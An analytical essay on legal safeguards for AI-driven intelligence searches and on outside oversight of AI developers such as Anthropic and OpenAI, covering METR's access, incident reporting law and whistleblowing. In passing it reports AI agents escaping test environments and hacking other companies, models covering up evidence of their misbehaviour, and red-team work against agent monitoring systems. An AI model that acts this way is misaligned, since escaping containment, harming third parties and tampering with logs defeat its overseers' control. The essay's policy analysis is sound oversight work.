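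The Texas Law Review note proposes a test of "human observability". An automated action deserves closer legal scrutiny if it makes private information observable, either by showing it to someone or by acting on it in the world. The no-fly listing would meet this test, but the labels would not while they stayed inside the system. The idea builds on work by the law professor Orin Kerr, who left AI out of his analysis because its workings are opaque.

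The observability test works well for a single search but less well when a model takes several steps. A model might read the dealer's mail, learn the name of his shipping agent, search for the agent and write a report that never mentions the dealer. Nobody would have seen anything the dealer wrote. The FISC's definition would probably cover this, because the model used his messages for intelligence analysis, but it's unclear whether the observability test would.

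The note also concludes that current AI probably can't run Section 702 queries lawfully, because each query needs a factual reason before anyone searches the data. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model could draft a reason from the case file before the search. It is harder to say whether a court should accept a reason that no person has thought about.

The law can apply different safeguards at different stages. Recording and testing should begin when processing does, because overseers can't check an index they don't know exists. Requiring a specific justification makes more sense once information about an American reaches a person or determines what the software does next.

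### Redefining a query

The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (S. 4082) would define a query as the use of terms, "through manual or automated means", to retrieve anything from the collection. The definition would include searches of a subset of the collection, however the agency created it. Wyden introduced the bill in March 2026 with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues.

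Its protections would apply if a search used a term linked to an American or to someone in the United States, or if a significant purpose was to find information about such people. The question about who is organising a protest would therefore be covered if the protest was in Chicago. Each query would need a record of its terms, date, user and factual basis. The agency would have to attribute each automated search to the employee who was its "proximate cause", so that responsibility could not be shifted to the software.

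The bill would still not cover the dealer, because an analyst who asks who is helping the broker has no American in mind, even though the answer turns out to be one. A rule based on results would work better. When a model's answer identified an American, the software would hide that passage until the analyst had given a reason and obtained any approval the law required. The software would sometimes get people's nationality wrong, as agents also do.

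The word "terms" may also be too narrow, because a model that read every message in order might not be using a term to retrieve anything. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check*, which supports the bill, warns that a model could scan the database continuously for certain sentiments or attributes.

ARI also points out that the bill requires a warrant to read messages but not to see whether a person appears in the database. One hit reveals little, but a model could search for the dealer's address paired with each of thousands of other words and infer from the hits what he writes about. Each search would have to be recorded and have a foreign intelligence purpose, and a court might treat such hits as content. A limit on repeated searches for one person would be a simpler protection.

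### Recording and testing the model

A log kept at the data store would record a model's searches as well as an agent's. Auditors would also need the prompt (the instructions someone gave the model), the exact version of the model, every message it read and its answer. The answer has to be kept because a model may respond differently to the same question the next day.

Software could use this record to check for broken masks by comparing the names in an answer with those in the prompt and in the messages the model read. If a name appeared only in the answer, the model must have inferred it, recalled it from training or made it up, and an auditor should find out which.

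The log would show what the model read but not why it chose the dealer. The model can generate an explanation, but that explanation may be plausible but untrue. US intelligence standards require analysts to give sources for their claims so that readers can check them. A model can also cite messages, although Just Security considers this kind of safeguard unproven in intelligence work.

Engineers can learn more by testing the model on invented messages before an agency uses it. They could measure how often it shows information about irrelevant Americans or identifies Americans whose names are masked. They could also ask it to justify 100 searches that have no valid basis. If it wrote convincing reasons for 90 of them, auditors would know not to trust its reasons. The engineers would need to repeat the tests after every update.

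Testing is much less useful for predictions about people. If a model flags a man as a likely attacker and he never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. Analysts may also trust a confident answer too easily, so having a person approve each prediction would not solve the problem.

### Which checks can keep up?

Suppose 1,000 analysts each give a model ten tasks a day, and each task leads to 50 searches. That makes 500,000 searches a day, about 67 times the number of US person query terms the FBI used in all of 2025. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each search could check 48 a day, so reviewing all of them would take more than 10,000 people. Spending ten minutes on each task as a whole would take about 208 people, though they would see less detail.

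A random sample of 300 searches would still measure common errors. But if one search in 10,000 broke the rules, the sample would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of the day's 50 violations.

| Check | Effect of machine volume | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Court review of the rules | Still works, since one set of rules can cover any number of searches | The government describes each model and what it may do |
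| Log at the data store | Still works, but needs more storage | Add prompts, model versions and answers |
| Random sampling | Measures common errors but misses rare ones | Sample sensitive subjects more heavily |
| Lawyer's approval of each search | Becomes impractical | Approve a task and its limits in advance |
| Human audit of every US person query | Becomes impractical | Software checks all of them; people check a sample of its decisions |
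| Written reasons | A model can produce them in bulk | Link each fact to a document the agent had before searching |
| Masking | Fails if a model can combine enough reports | Restrict which reports it can read together |
| Yearly count of query terms | Leaves out semantic searches | Count the Americans whose information staff saw |

Auditors will probably need models of their own, since nothing else could read 500,000 records a day. A model could check whether the document cited for a search contains what the agent claimed, which is tedious work for a person. But it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Suppose 2 per cent of the searches, or 10,000 a day, are improper. An independent auditor that misses a tenth of them would miss 1,000. If the auditor is the same model and repeats 80 per cent of the original misjudgements, it would miss 8,000.

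Overseers should therefore choose a different model from the agency's and run it on computers the agency doesn't control. They should also have people check some of the searches the model passes as well as the ones it flags, because otherwise they would never see what the model missed.

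## What carries over to the oversight of AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are hard to oversee for some of the same reasons as the agencies that use them. They know far more about their systems than outsiders do, keep much of that knowledge confidential, and are often the ones who report their own failures. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic revealed in its own risk report.

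In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects that comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives an evaluator, whereas a government regulator has real power over a bank. Comparing AI developers with intelligence agencies is a further inference, and it works better for some mechanisms than for others.

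### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

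Anthropic's reasons for confidentiality are that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason resembles an intelligence agency's case for hiding its methods. The second has no close equivalent in intelligence, and a company could more easily stretch it to cover embarrassing facts.

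The first large test of these arrangements was an inquiry into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the inquiry for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

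METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the report's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

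That table is better than what the English courts received in the Agent X case, where no one disclosed that the open version of an external review left out IPCO's inquiry. Intelligence overseers could use a similar table, since a list of missing evidence can often be published without the evidence.

The inquiry also let an outsider compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

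The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was hardly a lie, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A duty of candour is meant to prevent this kind of omission. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

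Gyges is therefore right about METR's lack of authority, but too quick to dismiss what it can achieve by publishing. His other objections concern METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

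Money is less of a problem. METR relies mainly on donations, refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. An evaluator funded this way still needs a company's permission to assess it again, even though it doesn't need the company's fees.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

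OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

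The table compares the terms for three of the teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
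| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions but cannot veto | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions |
| What the team may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what staff said | Effects of redactions, and any refusal of access |

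Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The committee comes closest to being an overseer with full access to the findings, but it is part of the organisation under review.

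The other two teams have different tasks, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

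OpenAI can also delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but without a fixed limit it could turn into the kind of wait that has kept the FISC's March 2026 opinion from the public.

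Under the rule on interviews, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a safety monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what it was. The rule has a sensible purpose, because one person's recollection can be wrong, as the Agent X case showed. But in that case the organisation's formal account was false, and this rule gives the formal account priority.

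Assessors also have difficulty choosing whom to interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

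A dispute over access broke out within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026)). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Outsiders can't tell who is right about the agreement, but they know about the dispute only because Apollo, unlike the special advocates in the Agent X case, was free to describe it.

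Even brief access can be worthwhile if evaluators are allowed to attack a system. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from another research group also found a number of vulnerabilities.

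### What companies must report

These assessments are voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health.

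California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is little to a company that spends billions on computing. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet the Californian and European requirements.

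The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone, that might not count in California, but in Europe it could well be a cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days.

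Like the FISC's reporting rule, these deadlines apply only to what the company discovers, so they too depend on the company logging a problem, noticing it and recognising it for what it is.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both developers how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

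The AI Act's exemption for research doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on a real company looks more like real-world testing than laboratory work. Some lawyers argue, however, that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. The developers could also argue that they never meant to test anything outside the laboratory.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it fined companies heavily for incidents they had reported promptly, others would have a reason to search less hard for incidents of their own. A sensible policy would reduce the fine when a company reports an incident promptly and increase it sharply when a company conceals one.

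### Protection for staff who speak up

An AI company employee who exposes wrongdoing is in a much stronger legal position than an intelligence officer who does the same. She doesn't normally handle classified information, so the Espionage Act is rarely a threat. US law also protects her from trade secret liability if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

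California's 2025 act adds protection for employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken any law. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. British law has no similar provisions for insiders who approach IPCO.

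However, the act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a lawful but dangerous practice would have to rely on more general laws. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. Since August 2026 it has protected people, including contractors and job applicants, who report breaches of the AI Act, and in some circumstances it protects those who go public.

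Company policies fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, and a hotline introduced in 2024 accepts anonymous reports. The company's own staff handle reports about possible legal or policy violations, so an employee who distrusts its leaders may prefer to go to a regulator.

AIWI, a group that advises insiders at AI companies, cites research showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't establish this, because most people probably complain internally first. If 95 per cent of whistleblowers reported internally and they accounted for 90 per cent of retaliation cases, internal reporting would be the safer choice.

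### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies can't tap phones, imprison people or classify documents. Their secrecy rests on contracts and trade secret law, which a legislature can override, so governments could give evaluators a legal right to enter without a company's consent. But companies also have rights that agencies lack, including the right to challenge a regulator in court, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

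People harmed by an AI company are more likely to find out than people harmed by secret surveillance. Hugging Face could investigate an attack on its own systems and sue over any damage, whereas the machine-tool dealer in Ohio will probably never learn that an agent read his mail. This gives developers a stronger reason than the FBI has to report an incident before someone else does. Lawsuits are much less useful for near misses, which have no victim, and for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

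Outsiders can also test a model once a company releases it, whereas nobody outside government can experiment with the NSA's search tools. But they can't test models a company keeps for internal use, so Transluce's agreement restricts publication about models the public has no other way to learn about.

Competition can both help and hinder the oversight of AI developers. Customers can leave a developer they distrust, and rivals can look for faults in its products. But a company that discloses more than its competitors may lose business or give away research, and Anthropic justified its redactions by citing the risk of helping other developers. The NSA has no commercial rival that gains when the agency admits a violation. A law that required every developer to disclose the same facts would remove much of this disadvantage.

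Several governments may oversee the same company, which makes it harder for one friendly government to protect it. But each may see only part of the problem. If regulators used a common form for incident reports and were allowed to share them, officials in Brussels and California could notice if a developer had described the same event differently to each.

Evaluators of AI companies also lack clear standards. A lawyer auditing an FBI query can ask whether it was reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies seldom make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, giving evaluators more access won't be enough,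 because two honest teams could read the same files and disagree about the danger. The case for publishing evidence would also be stronger, since other researchers need to see the methods to improve them.

Finally, an AI model may interfere with the records of its own behaviour, which a database of intercepted messages can't do. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as critical security infrastructure. To guard against tampering by its models as well as its staff, a developer could keep the logs of the models' actions where the models can't alter them and send an outside evaluator a cryptographic commitment to the logs every night, as the FBI could do with its query log.
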